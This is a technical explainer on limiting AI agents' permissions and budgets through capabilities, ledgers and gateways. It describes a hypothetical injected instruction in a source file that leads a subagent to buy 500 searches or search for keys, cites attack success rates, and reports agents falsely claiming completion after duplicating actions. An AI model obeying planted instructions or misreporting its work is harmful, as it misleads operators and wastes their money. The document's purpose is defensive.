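### Account permissions and capabilities

On most computers, a program has all the permissions of the user who starts it. If an engineer can read 200 projects and buy services on the company's account, so can a script that an agent launches as that engineer, even if the script's task is to read one folder.

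A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants stated rights over it. A program that relies on capabilities can do only what its tokens permit. The operating system KeyKOS works this way and calls its capabilities keys. A KeyKOS program gains no authority from its owner or creator, and must specify a particular key for every action (Hardy, *KeyKOS Architecture*, 1985).

This also prevents the confused deputy problem. Suppose a test runner can write to any file, and an agent that isn't allowed to change the billing records tells it to save a log over them. The operating system allows this under account permissions because the test runner has the right to write there. With capabilities, the agent would have to send a key to the file along with its request, which it can't do because it doesn't have one.

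Programs in KeyKOS can copy the keys they hold but cannot forge new ones, because only the kernel can access the bits inside a key (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*). Agents on different machines share no kernel, so a gateway has to check their tokens instead. In *Bounded Agents*, the gateway holds a signed record of each session's permissions, and any change to the record invalidates the signature.

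### Giving a child the right to read one folder

Attenuation means passing on a permission with equal or narrower rights. *Bounded Agents* computes a child's permissions by keeping only the resources, actions and classes of data that appear in both the parent's permissions and the child's role. The child also inherits all of its parent's forbidden combinations of actions, and its role can add more.

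Suppose the main agent is allowed to read a repository, run its tests and buy web searches. It assigns a subagent to summarise the code in one folder, `src/dates`.

| | Main agent has | Child's role needs | Child receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Whole repository, test runner, search service | `src/dates` | `src/dates` |
| Actions | Read, run, buy | Read | Read |
| Forbidden combination | Read confidential files and send data outside | None added | Read confidential files and send data outside |

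If the child then starts a helper and requests permission for it to run tests, the helper doesn't get that permission, because the child doesn't have it either. Software outside the model determines which permissions are granted, so a child cannot gain more by writing a more persuasive request.

Even read-only access can be too broad if the folder contains other credentials. In KeyKOS, a program with an ordinary right to fetch keys from a data structure could find one that let it change something further down. The developers added a "sense key" to prevent this. When a program fetches a key through a sense key, it receives either a read-only version or an empty key. An API key in a text file has no such protection, because anyone who reads the file can use the key.

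### Why attenuation does not conserve a budget

Suppose the main agent has $10 for searches and gives each of two subagents a token to spend up to $10. Both tokens pass the attenuation check because neither allows more than the main agent's own permission. Together, the subagents can then spend $20, with a valid token for every purchase.

Spending depletes a budget, so an agent can't simply copy it to each subagent as it can an ordinary permission. The same is true of a permission with a set number of uses, because each independent copy would allow the full number.

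The token should name an account in the ledger, and the ledger, not the token, should record the balance. In a shared pool, both children's tokens name the same account. In a split, each child's token names a separate account funded from the parent's. In either case, a copied token draws on the same account as the original, so copying it doesn't increase the budget.

### Meters and space banks in KeyKOS

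KeyKOS combined capabilities with budgets in this way. Tymshare, which sold computer time, began developing the system in 1975, partly because it wanted more accurate accounting than any system then offered. KeyKOS entered production in January 1983.

A meter in KeyKOS is an account for processor time and some other resources. Every running program needs a key to a meter, and each meter has a key to a superior one, in a chain that ends at a meter built into the kernel. Every meter in the chain records what the program uses as it runs, which is the ancestor charging described earlier.

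Suppose a job's meter holds 60 seconds and each of its two programs has its own meter holding 40. If the first program uses all 40, only 20 remain on the job's meter, so the second program must stop after 20 seconds even though its own meter still has 20 left. The kernel then calls a separate program, the meter's keeper, which can add time and restart the stopped program or leave it waiting. The interruption is invisible to the stopped program.

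Refilling a meter requires a service key, which is separate from the key that lets a program draw on the meter. A parent could hold the service key to its child's meter and refill it freely, but the child's use would still count against the parent's own meter.

KeyKOS manages storage through space banks. A program with a key to a bank can allocate pages of 4,096 bytes each and return them later. If a department buys the right to one megabyte, it receives a key to a bank of 256 pages. The department can create smaller banks under its own, each with a separate limit. The holder of a bank's key can also reclaim everything allocated from that bank in one operation, which replaces all keys to those pages with empty ones. A harness could use a similar operation to recover a subagent's storage without finding each file or program that still uses it.

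*Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) points out that a meter does not guarantee when a program will receive its time. This matters for real-time systems such as flight control, where time that arrives after a deadline is useless. It matters less for agents, which can usually use a token just as well an hour later.

One design for the seL4 operating-system kernel gives a program a capability for a set amount of processor time in each period. A flight controller might get 2 milliseconds in every 100, or 2% of one processor. This limits how fast the program can use processor time, but not how much it can use in total.

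### Splitting memory in seL4

seL4 controls memory by splitting it. When the machine starts, the kernel sets aside the memory it needs for itself and gives the first program capabilities to the rest, known as untyped memory. Each capability covers one region, and its holder can divide the region into smaller ones or turn parts of it into objects such as threads.

*Kernel Design for Isolation and Assurance of Physical Memory* (Elkaduwe, Derrin and Elphinstone) gives two rules for dividing a region of memory. New objects must lie entirely inside the parent region and must not overlap. A program with an 8 MB region can therefore create two 4 MB regions for its children, but not a third. Copying the capability to the region doesn't give the program more memory, because both copies refer to the same 8 MB.

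seL4's rules also cover memory that the kernel uses on a program's behalf. When a program starts a thread, the kernel's records for that thread have to fit in the program's untyped memory. In many other systems, the kernel allocates its own memory for these records, so a program can exhaust the kernel's memory while staying within its own limit. An agent budget has a similar gap if it counts a subagent's own calls but not the model call that summarises its conversation.

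Before reusing a region of memory, seL4 revokes every capability derived from it. The kernel can find them all because it links each capability to those made from it. Without revocation, a program could keep using memory that the kernel had given to another program.

Letting a program divide its own allowance can also be faster than sending each request to a central manager. Elkaduwe and colleagues ran Linux on their kernel and on a similar one where a manager handled each allocation. Operations that needed new memory, such as starting a process, took 31–45% less time on their kernel. Other operations improved by only 6–11%, which they attribute partly to hand-optimised code. For agents, the equivalent is a subagent that draws on its own allowance without changing the main balance at every call.

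### Agent libOS: several checks for every action

Agent libOS, the system Zhang describes, applies these ideas to agents. It separates the tools a model can see from the actions an agent may take. An agent can learn a new skill, write a new tool or start a child, but none of these gives it new rights over existing files or services.

Before each action, the software checks that the agent has a capability for it, that the task's ceiling allows it, that it satisfies a fixed policy or has a person's approval, and that it fits the budget. The action must pass all four checks. The ceiling separately limits what this task may do, whatever other rights the agent holds. The table shows how this would work for five requests.

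| Request | Capability | Task ceiling | Policy or approval | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in `src/dates` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Buy a search without the right to do so | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Publish code when the task allows only local changes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a branch after a person has said no | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
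| Run tests when no tool calls remain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The software makes these checks at the point where an action reaches a file or service. Just before the action starts, it repeats any check whose result could have changed. Checking only inside the tool would be weaker, because the agent might reach the same file through another tool.

The budget covers model calls, tool calls, data read and written, processor time, peak memory and several other resources. Each charge also counts against the budget of every ancestor. The software can save an agent's state and start a copy from it later. The copy loses permissions that have expired or that allow only a set number of uses, and the software reserves the copy's budget from its current parent instead of duplicating the original agent's budget.

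Agent libOS lets agents write new tools in TypeScript and runs those tools in a restricted environment. The tools cannot import other code, and they can reach resources only by sending requests to the runtime, which applies the same checks as it does for built-in tools. The operator sets the addresses and credentials for outside services. A generated tool can select a registered service by name, but it cannot supply another address or key.

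A separate set of checks controls where information may go. The software labels data by sensitivity and refuses to send it to a recipient that the operator has not cleared for that level. The labels remain when an agent starts a subagent, so the agent cannot get around these checks by passing a secret to the subagent.

Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks, including attempts to gain rights through new tools, children and saved states. The system passed both the success check and the safety check on all 33. None of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised, and the system did not refuse any permitted action. Zhang also removed some protections one at a time and compared the system with simpler wrappers around the tools.

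| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| No narrowing of rights when an agent forks | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| No separation between agents' memory | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Plain tool wrapper | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

These tasks followed fixed scripts, so they tested the software's checks, not a model's behavior. Zhang deliberately made the wrappers simple, and their results do not represent commercial products. Another 12 runs, all using the same real model and settings, met the safety and usefulness criteria on software maintenance, customer service, research and data analysis. The 33 tasks covered files, shell commands, child agents and outside services, but Zhang does not list budgets among the areas tested, so the perfect score is weak evidence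 that the charges to ancestors work.

Zhang also says that the system is not a kernel-level sandbox. If an agent has permission to run an ordinary program, that program can use the full permissions of the machine's user account and bypass the runtime. A malicious instruction in a file can still make an agent waste its budget or take a harmful action that its permissions allow. Zhang recommends containers or virtual machines where operators need stronger isolation.

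### Six ceilings in Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* limits total potential harm, data sensitivity, and combinations of actions across domains, in addition to the ceilings on delegation depth, irreversible effects and compute mentioned earlier. When a parent creates a subagent, whatever the parent has already used counts against the subagent.

Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1 for potential harm, which the paper calls blast radius. The score is based on how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer's personal record 0.72. Each agent has a ceiling on its total score, and by default a child's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. If the main agent's ceiling is 1.00, its children have 0.70 and its grandchildren 0.49. A child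 could not access the customer record, and a grandchild could edit one team document but not two.

The paper proves that an agent can never reach more than the agents above it. The proof covers only one chain of delegation at a time, so siblings can together exceed this ceiling, as they can with compute. If three children each edit a team document, they use 1.20 in total, which is above the main agent's ceiling of 1.00, although none exceeds 0.70.

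The tests also included 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-overs. The software allowed the 23 requests it should have allowed and refused the other 76. In separate tests, it refused a third money transfer when the limit was two, and refused an agent that acted beyond the depth ceiling. The paper does not name a test of the ceiling on computing cost.

One attack succeeded because the software is designed to keep a separate history for each session. An agent read confidential data in one session and sent it out in another, and the software did not connect the two. If a job's budget is also tracked separately for each session, the harness must keep the whole job in one session or carry the totals from one session to the next.

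Narrow permissions also don't stop an agent from taking permitted actions that are harmful or wasteful. On a public set of attacks, the software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which required a forbidden combination of actions. But 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the agent had permission to take it. A subagent permitted to buy searches can likewise spend its whole allowance on useless ones.

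### Credentials for a program that calls a model

The time-zone script in the date-library job needs access to a model, but it doesn't need the company's API key. The job credential described earlier can be narrowed for a single script, so that it works only at the metering gateway, expires soon and has its own allowance:

1. The agent asks the harness to run the script, and states which model it needs and how many tokens it expects to use.
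2. The harness sets aside an allowance in the ledger. The gateway issues a credential tied to `job-7f3a`, with one permitted model and an expiry time.
3. The harness starts the script in a sandbox that has no other credentials and can connect only to the gateway.
4. The gateway reserves the cost of each request, adds the provider's key and forwards the request. The script never receives that key.
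5. When the script ends or the credential expires, the gateway refuses new requests. The ledger settles any requests still in progress and returns the unused allowance.

Suppose the allowance is 300,000 tokens, enough for 120 of the script's 400 requests, and the credential lasts 15 minutes. After 120 requests, the agent could examine the results and decide whether to ask for more tokens. If the script started ten workers with copies of the credential, all ten would still share the 300,000 tokens.

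A leaked credential would also do less damage. If the script wrote it to a public log, only someone who could reach the gateway could use it, and they would have at most 15 minutes to spend what remained of the allowance. With a provider's ordinary key, that person could keep spending until the organisation reached its limit or someone cancelled the key.

The sandbox must block both direct and indirect routes to a model provider. A web proxy that forwards requests to any address is an indirect route. A tool that runs outside the sandbox can be another if it accepts requests from the script and has its own API key for a model.

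Agent libOS applies much of this to the tools agents write for it, since the operator holds the keys and each model call needs a token reservation. An ordinary Python script an agent runs from the shell still needs the sandbox, because Agent libOS does not control the script's network traffic.

This arrangement makes development less convenient. Programmers have to direct their software to the gateway instead of the provider, and some libraries may not allow that. A script can no longer download a missing package or read documentation online unless the operator provides an approved copy or route. Before a job can use a new paid service, someone has to add it to the gateway. Long-running scripts need a way to renew their credentials, and if the gateway fails, every job that depends on it stops.

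*Bounded Agents* gives some idea of how much strict controls can reduce task completion, although it restricted actions rather than network routes. In 949 test cases, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when the researcher simulated a person who gave approval. An operator can reduce such losses by preparing approved routes for common needs before the job starts.

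### When a subagent inherits every tool

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition narrows the list. These include tools from connected outside servers, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation. A developer who asks only for a subagent that summarises `src/dates` may therefore create one that can also edit files, run commands and use paid services.

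Kelly observes in *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default* that most subagents start without their parent's conversation but with all its tools. Kelly's company sells controls for agents, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but the documentation supports this point. The default is convenient because a subagent rarely fails for lack of a tool. If a developer leaves out a tool the subagent needs, the subagent works without it and gets no error message.

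The extra tools matter most when something misleads the subagent. Suppose a file in `src/dates` contains a hidden instruction to search the web 500 times. A subagent that can only read the folder might waste some of its tokens or write a false summary, but one that has inherited the search tool might buy the searches. With a shell, it could also look for keys on the machine and write a program that uses them.

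Developers can list the tools a subagent may use or the ones to remove. If a tool appears in both lists, Claude Code removes it. But when a subagent's memory feature is on, Claude Code adds the tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if the developer listed only other tools. A developer who wants a read-only subagent should therefore leave memory off or remove the writing and editing tools.

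A list of tools also doesn't limit which folders a subagent can read, so the harness needs a separate control for that, such as a sandbox that contains only `src/dates`. If the list includes a shell, removing other tools does little to restrict the subagent, because shell commands can do much of the same work.

A shorter tool list does not always save money. Zhang compared agents that saw every tool from the start with agents that loaded groups of tools as needed, with the same permissions in both cases. Loading tools as needed reduced average input from 104,238 tokens to 71,246, but raised output from 6,797 to 10,109 and nearly doubled the number of model calls. At the Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, and ignoring the cost of writing to the cache, the average run would cost about $0.73 with tools loaded as needed but only $0.47 with all tools visible, because the provider served most of the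 longer tool list from its cache. This result does not justify letting subagents inherit every tool, because giving a subagent a short fixed list avoids the extra calls to load tools.

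## Keeping the account right after crashes and lost replies

Job credentials can force every charge through the ledger, but the ledger can still become inaccurate when a program crashes or the network loses a reply. Zhu and Wang give the example of a job that is allowed two payments and has two workers, A and B, each allowed one.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A reserves its payment and sends the request, but the network loses the reply.
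3. After a timeout, the harness assumes that A has died and refunds A's unit to the main agent.
4. B receives the refunded unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment, which was only slow, completes.

The mistaken refund in step 3 let the job make three payments on a budget of two. A check of the allowances alone would have missed this, because the workers' allowances never added up to more than two.

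### Why waiting longer is not enough

When a request times out, the harness can't determine whether the service never received it, has completed it, or is still working on it. Waiting longer is safe only if the service guarantees a maximum time for handling a request.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine hosted models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. In one experiment with four of the models, requests timed out but still completed between 40 seconds and two hours later. The table shows how often each method carried out every action exactly once.

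| Method | Exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides what to do | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, check, then retry if needed | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, check, then retry if needed | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Send the same key with every attempt | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When every delayed request completed after exactly 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds raised the success rate to 99%. Waiting therefore works well when the delay has a short, known limit.

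Even a careful agent cannot reliably prevent duplicate actions by itself. When a service had completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The ledger should therefore never settle a charge based on the agent's report.

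### Recording an action before sending it

Zhu and Wang prevent the unsafe refund with a stricter form of reservation and settlement:

1. The harness saves the reservation, along with the action's details, in storage that survives a crash.
2. It gives the action a stable key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry.
3. In one database transaction, it marks the money as possibly spent and the request as ready to send.
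4. It sends the request through a gateway, which records each key and never carries out the same key twice.
5. If a receipt arrives, the ledger settles the charge. If not, the whole reservation stays charged, and the harness asks the gateway what happened to that key.
6. The ledger releases the full reservation only on proof that the action did not happen and never will.

That proof requires the gateway to confirm that it never accepted the request and to block the request from being accepted later. Zhu and Wang call this block a fence. Without it, a delayed request could arrive and be accepted just after the gateway reported finding nothing. A fence alone is not proof, because it does not cancel a request that the gateway has already accepted.

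The order of the steps determines what the harness can safely do after a crash.

| When the harness crashes | What it does after restarting |
|---|---|
| Before saving the reservation | Starts again, because it has sent nothing |
| After saving the reservation, before marking the request ready | Returns the full amount, because it cannot have sent the request |
| After marking the request ready, before sending it | Keeps the amount charged and asks the gateway |
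| After the gateway has acted, before settlement | Gets the receipt from the gateway and settles the charge |

In the third case, the job temporarily loses the use of money it has not spent. If the harness marked the request only after sending it, a crash between those two steps would be worse, because the request would appear in the records as if it had never been sent, and the restarted harness would refund a payment that might have gone through.

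### Choosing a key that stays the same

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. A retry can therefore get a different key from the original attempt. If the time is rounded down to the minute, an attempt at 12:00:50 and a retry at 12:01:10 have different keys. A replacement agent with a new identity would also produce a new key for the same action. Two identical purchases that the user wants could receive the same key if the agent makes them in the same clock minute.

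It is safer to create an identifying key once for each intended action and save it with the reservation, so that a restarted harness can read the old key instead of computing a new one. The harness should create the key, because agents do not always manage keys reliably. In Li's tests with services that accepted keys, agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries caused a duplicate. On two occasions, an agent made up a new key for the retry, and the service repeated the action both times.

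The first attempt needs a key even if nothing appears to go wrong. A network can deliver a request twice without reporting an error, so the agent has no reason to check. Most of the simulated services' actions did not accept keys, and the strongest models' runs ended with a duplicate in 74% of these cases. Automatic retries by ordinary client software are also dangerous without a key. They reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

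Agents create a further difficulty because they may not repeat the same request. After a timeout, an agent may change the details, split the request into parts or switch to another tool (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,152 runs in which an agent could not tell whether an action had succeeded. In 39.8% of them, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. Converting requests to a standard form before comparing them reduced the share of equivalent requests that the software missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

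If uncertain actions remain charged, a job stays within its budget even when the keys fail to match and it buys something twice. Suppose an agent with a $100 budget orders a $40 part, receives no reply and orders the same part from another shop. The second shop cannot recognise the first shop's key, so the job may end up with two parts. But the first $40 is still charged, so the second order has to fit in the remaining $60.

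### Six places where the money can be

Zhu and Wang require the ledger to satisfy this equation after every step, even if the next event is a crash:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

The issued amount is the job's original budget. The equation applies separately to each resource.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | An agent may still spend it |
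| In transit | It has left one ledger, but another has not yet accepted it |
| Reserved | The harness has set it aside for an action it has not yet cleared for sending |
| Quarantined | It covers an action that may have been sent and whose outcome is unknown |
| Committed | A receipt confirms that the job spent it |
| Forfeited | The operator has written it off because nobody could establish the outcome |

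With these rules, the job with two payments would have stayed within its budget.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker receives one unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B makes its payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A's request becomes ready to send | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The timeout expires | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The gateway confirms A's payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

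Nothing was in transit or forfeited at any of these points, so every row adds up to 2. The timeout doesn't change the ledger, and B never receives a second unit to spend.

Keeping reserved and quarantined money separate prevents a common recovery error, in which a cleanup program releases every old reservation. After a crash, the harness can return reserved money once its own records show that it could not have sent the request, but it cannot do this with quarantined money.

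The ledger records any proof of the outcome that arrives later, but it never makes forfeited money available again. The operator may therefore lose some budget unnecessarily, but nobody can spend the same money twice.

The ledger settles each reservation only once. If a receipt shows that an action cost $7.30, a repeated copy of that receipt changes nothing. A second receipt showing $8.20 for the same action would contradict the first, so the ledger rejects it and someone has to investigate.

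The equation can balance even when receipts are wrong, as with the inaccurate usage reports described earlier. Zhu and Wang therefore also require that every real action match exactly one ledger entry, and that the budget cover all confirmed actions plus the most that uncertain ones could use.

### Replacing a worker that may come back

A worker that seems dead may only have lost its connection. If the harness gives its allowance to a replacement, both workers may try to spend it. Zhu and Wang solve this with a generation number for each allowance. Before starting the replacement, the harness raises the number at the gateway, which then refuses new requests from the old worker.

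Suppose the old worker had ten units. It spent six, never used three and left one uncertain. Under these rules, the harness must settle the uncertain unit or write it off before giving the replacement a budget. If it writes the unit off, the replacement receives three units, not four.

The gateway has to check the generation number itself. If only the ledger checked it, an old worker that could still contact the gateway could spend money that now belonged to its replacement.

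### When workers lose contact with each other

A network partition is a failure that divides a system into parts that cannot communicate. Suppose workers A and B share a pool with one payment left when a partition separates them. Zhu and Wang show that the pool cannot remain fully usable on both sides:

1. If only A wants to pay, A should be able to use the last unit without waiting for B.
2. If only B wants to pay, B should be able to do the same.
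3. If both want to pay, neither knows about the other. A has exactly the same information as in the first case, and B has the same information as in the second, so both pay.

If each worker decides at random whether to spend the last unit, sometimes both will, and the job will exceed its budget. The job has to either give up the strict limit or bar at least one of the workers from spending that unit.

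An allowance given in advance avoids this conflict. If the last unit belongs to A, A can spend it during the partition and B cannot. This is another advantage of a split over a shared pool. But if A runs out while B has plenty left, A has to wait until the network recovers.

This solution comes from databases, where many long-running orders may need to change the same number, such as the quantity of a product in stock. Escrow methods, which date from the 1980s, let each order reserve the quantity it needs without locking the record against other orders. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) describes escrow as giving each process a share of the operations that would otherwise require coordination.

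*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) applies the method to copies of a database in different places. In its example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so the copies may subtract 30 in total. Three copies can each receive the right to subtract 10. Each copy checks only its own remaining rights, and together they can never take the counter below 10.

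An agent budget needs more than consistent counters because payments and messages happen outside the database. Two copies of a counter can later show the same, correct number even though a service has made one payment twice. Zhu and Wang therefore combine escrow with the rules for uncertain actions.

A crash or lost reply can also leave it unclear whether an allowance has moved from one ledger to another. The sender first subtracts the amount and marks it as in transit. A single shared record then changes once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". If the sender instead took the money back after a timeout, the receiver might still accept a delayed message, and both would have the money. When neither side can determine whether the transfer was accepted or cancelled, the amount stays in transit and nobody can spend it.

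### Subagents with two parents

The ledger can also count the same tokens twice when branches of the agent tree join, as in the earlier example of a test agent that receives work from both an editing agent and a reviewing agent. Suppose the two parents share a single allowance of 50,000 tokens. Software that adds one balance for each parent would give the test agent 100,000.

The balances alone don't show the error, because two references to the same 50,000 tokens look just like two separate allowances of 50,000. Zhu and Wang therefore treat each unit as a distinct item with exactly one owner. In practice, the ledger can record ranges instead of individual tokens.

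| Editing agent's reference | Reviewing agent's reference | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–50,000 | Tokens 50,001–100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens 1–50,000 | Tokens 1–50,000 | 50,000 |

If the ranges overlap, the ledger rejects the merge. If they are separate, it creates the combined balance and removes the old ones in a single transaction. If the old balances remained, the parents could continue to spend money that the test agent now held. The test agent can instead keep the two allowances separate and charge each new action to one of them.

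The harness needs separate records of which agents depend on each other's work and who owns each budget, because receiving work from another agent does not by itself entitle a subagent to that agent's budget.

### What the proofs and crash tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules preserve the ledger equation and keep confirmed and possible spending within the budget after any sequence of crashes, delays and repeated messages that the model allows. The proofs depend on several conditions. Every paid action must pass through the gateway, a condition that a script with a provider's ordinary key would break. The gateway must also recognise repeated keys, enforce each action's maximum cost and report outcomes accurately, and the ledger's storage must keep every completed change.

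Bounded model checking tests such rules by exploring every possible sequence of events in a deliberately small system. A model with two units of budget and two workers had 16,592 distinct states, and none broke the rules. When Zhu and Wang allowed refunds after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe sequence of a few steps.

A second, much smaller model covered transfers and subagents with two parents. It had four units and 21 states, and again no state broke the rules. A faulty version that accepted old records of returned allowances and did not check for overlaps produced eight claims on the four units.

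For the crash tests, the ledger and the gateway ran as separate processes, each with its own database. Across ten scenarios, the researchers killed processes nine times, including just before and just after important database changes. A separate checking program found no violations in any of the ten scenarios. When the researchers deliberately added a timeout refund, the program detected the error.

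These results support the recovery rules but provide little evidence about a full deployment. The tests used no hosted model, paid provider or production system. The crash tests did not cover subagents with two parents or transfers between ledgers. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops software for governing agents. They have not released the test programs with the paper.

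Li's experiments show how real models respond to lost replies. When every action accepted a key, the rate of duplicate actions fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. But the services were simulated and the tests counted duplicates, so they do not show whether a tree of agents would stay within a budget.

The guarantee also depends on what the outside service can do.

| What the service provides | What the ledger can guarantee |
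|---|---|
| It recognises keys, blocks old requests and reports outcomes | Real spending stays within the budget |
| It issues receipts but may carry out a repeated request again | The ledger makes no unsafe refunds, but uncertain money may stay locked up permanently |
| Only the agent reports what happened | The ledger adds up, but may not match real spending |

### The cost of keeping uncertain money charged

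Suppose a job has a $10 budget, and each model call reserves $1.00 but usually costs $0.20. If the network loses three replies and the gateway can't find out what happened, $3.00 stays reserved, although the calls probably cost no more than $0.60. Larger reservations therefore tie up more of the budget when outcomes are uncertain.

For cheap calls, the operator can write off the reservation. If each call reserves $1.00, a job that makes 1,000 calls and loses five replies gives up at most $5.00. But if a $400 order from a $500 budget has an unknown outcome, writing it off leaves only $100, and the job may have to stop. Large payments should therefore go through services that accept idempotency keys and can report what happened to an earlier request.

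A faulty or malicious agent can also lock up money by starting many actions and leaving their outcomes unclear. Zhu and Wang recommend limiting how much each child may reserve. They also advise operators to monitor money that is in transit, quarantined or forfeited separately from actual spending, because a job that appears to have spent little may have almost nothing left.

### When one central ledger is enough

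Most jobs don't need the full protocol. If all the agents use one gateway, the operator can keep a single ledger beside it. An agent that loses contact with the gateway cannot spend, but it could not have called a model anyway. Advance allowances for network partitions are useful when a job has gateways in several places and each must keep working if it loses contact with the others.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to stop an agent from using one approval more than once. One gave the agent a signed record of the approval, and the other kept the approval in a central server ledger. Both used the same saved state and database transactions, and both blocked every repeated use in the main tests. The protection came from the saved state, so a more elaborate signed record would not have helped.

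In 12,000 further tests, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve different points. No action exceeded its limit or happened twice when the outside service recognised keys, but duplicates occurred when it ignored them, even though the ledger was correct. The ledger's steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action, negligible beside a model call of several seconds.

A central ledger still has to save each reservation before the request leaves, reuse the same key and keep uncertain actions charged. Restoring an old backup can also erase recent charges. If a backup from noon shows $400 available and the ledger fails an hour later with only $100 left, restoring that backup would let the job spend $300 a second time. The operator can prevent this by keeping a log of later charges on another machine and applying it before the ledger accepts new requests.

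## Testing the account and finding what it misses

A ledger can balance while a job overspends, because charges that were never recorded don't affect the balance. An operator should therefore test the ledger against a second record, kept by the service that does the charging. A simulated model service is enough for most tests. The tester sets the cost of each call and the time each reply takes, and the service logs every request it carries out.

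The tester should also replace the agents' model with a fixed script. A real model might never try to start a subagent beyond the limit, and the test would then pass without checking the limit.

### Seven tests and their pass criteria

Each of the first six tests starts with a new job and a budget of 100,000 tokens. The gateway passes each one only if the total in the service's log stays within the budget, the ledger's entries add up to the amount issued, and any work that fits the budget goes ahead. Without the third condition, a gateway that refused every call would pass.

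1. Start siblings together near the limit. Bring spending to 80,000 tokens, then have ten subagents request a call at the same moment. Each call reserves 15,000 tokens and uses 12,000, so only one fits, and the job should end at 92,000. Repeat the test from 40,000, where exactly four calls should go through.
2. Exceed the limits on depth and number. Allow two generations of subagents and six starts in total. Have a second-generation subagent ask for a child, then have the main agent ask for a seventh subagent after the first six have finished. Both requests should fail before any model call, and neither should change a balance.
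3. Launch a program that outlives its parent. The program makes 20 calls of 1,000 tokens, one every ten seconds, and the agent that launched it stops just after the fifth. If the harness has 30 seconds to close the job, the service should receive at most eight calls. The job's cgroup should then be empty.
4. Crash a worker during a paid call. The ledger reserves 10,000 tokens, the service accepts the call and holds back its reply, and the tester kills the worker. All 10,000 should stay charged, and a replacement worker should be unable to spend them. When a receipt for 8,000 arrives, the ledger should return 2,000. Repeat the test by killing the gateway and then the ledger.
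5. Send a duplicate receipt. Deliver the same receipt for 8,000 tokens three times. Spending should rise only once. Then send a receipt for 9,000 for the same call, which the ledger should reject and report to a person.
6. Try a negative allowance. Request allowances of −5,000, infinity, "not a number" and 100,001. Every request should fail and leave the parent with 100,000.
7. Compare the ledger with the provider's invoice. Make 200 calls to a real provider from an account that nothing else uses, and wait until the provider's figures are final. The totals should agree within 1%, and each call in the provider's records should match one ledger entry.

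The race between siblings may appear only rarely. If it happens in 1% of attempts, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and even 300 runs have a 5% chance. It is more reliable to add a delay of a tenth of a second between the balance check and the reservation in a test version of the software. If another request can interrupt the two steps, all ten siblings will probably pass the check; otherwise, the delay changes nothing. The tester should check each child's allowance as well as the total, as Khan did in 60 trials with three subagents each, because the total can be correct even when one child has used another's share.

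The sixth test should also include very large amounts. Adding to the largest number a counter can store can turn the total negative. A signed 32-bit counter that records millionths of a dollar overflows just above $2,147. Khan's library doesn't rule out overflow by default, so the operator has to.

The invoice test should compare the number of calls as well as the total, because two errors can cancel each other out in the total. An invoice higher than the ledger points to a missed call, a wrong price or an incomplete usage report. A lower one may mean only that the ledger kept the full amount reserved for a call whose reply was lost. The 200 calls should include some that the client cancels partway through, because their usage figures may be missing. The tester should also make one extra call directly with the provider's key, to check that the comparison finds it.

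This test needs an account billed per token. The runs that Bartak describes used a subscription, so no invoice could confirm their estimated costs.

### An example of test results

The figures in this table are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

| Test | Expected total | Ledger | Service or provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten siblings, starting from 80,000 | 92,000 tokens | 92,000 | 92,000 | Pass |
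| Depth and number limits | 30,000 tokens | 30,000 | 30,000 | Pass |
| Program outlives its parent | At most 18,000 tokens | 16,000 | 30,000 | Fail |
| Worker crashes, before the receipt | 10,000 tokens charged | 10,000 | 8,000 | Pass |
| Worker crashes, after the receipt | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | Pass |
| Same receipt three times | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | Pass |
| Invalid allowances | 0 tokens | 0 | 0 | Pass |
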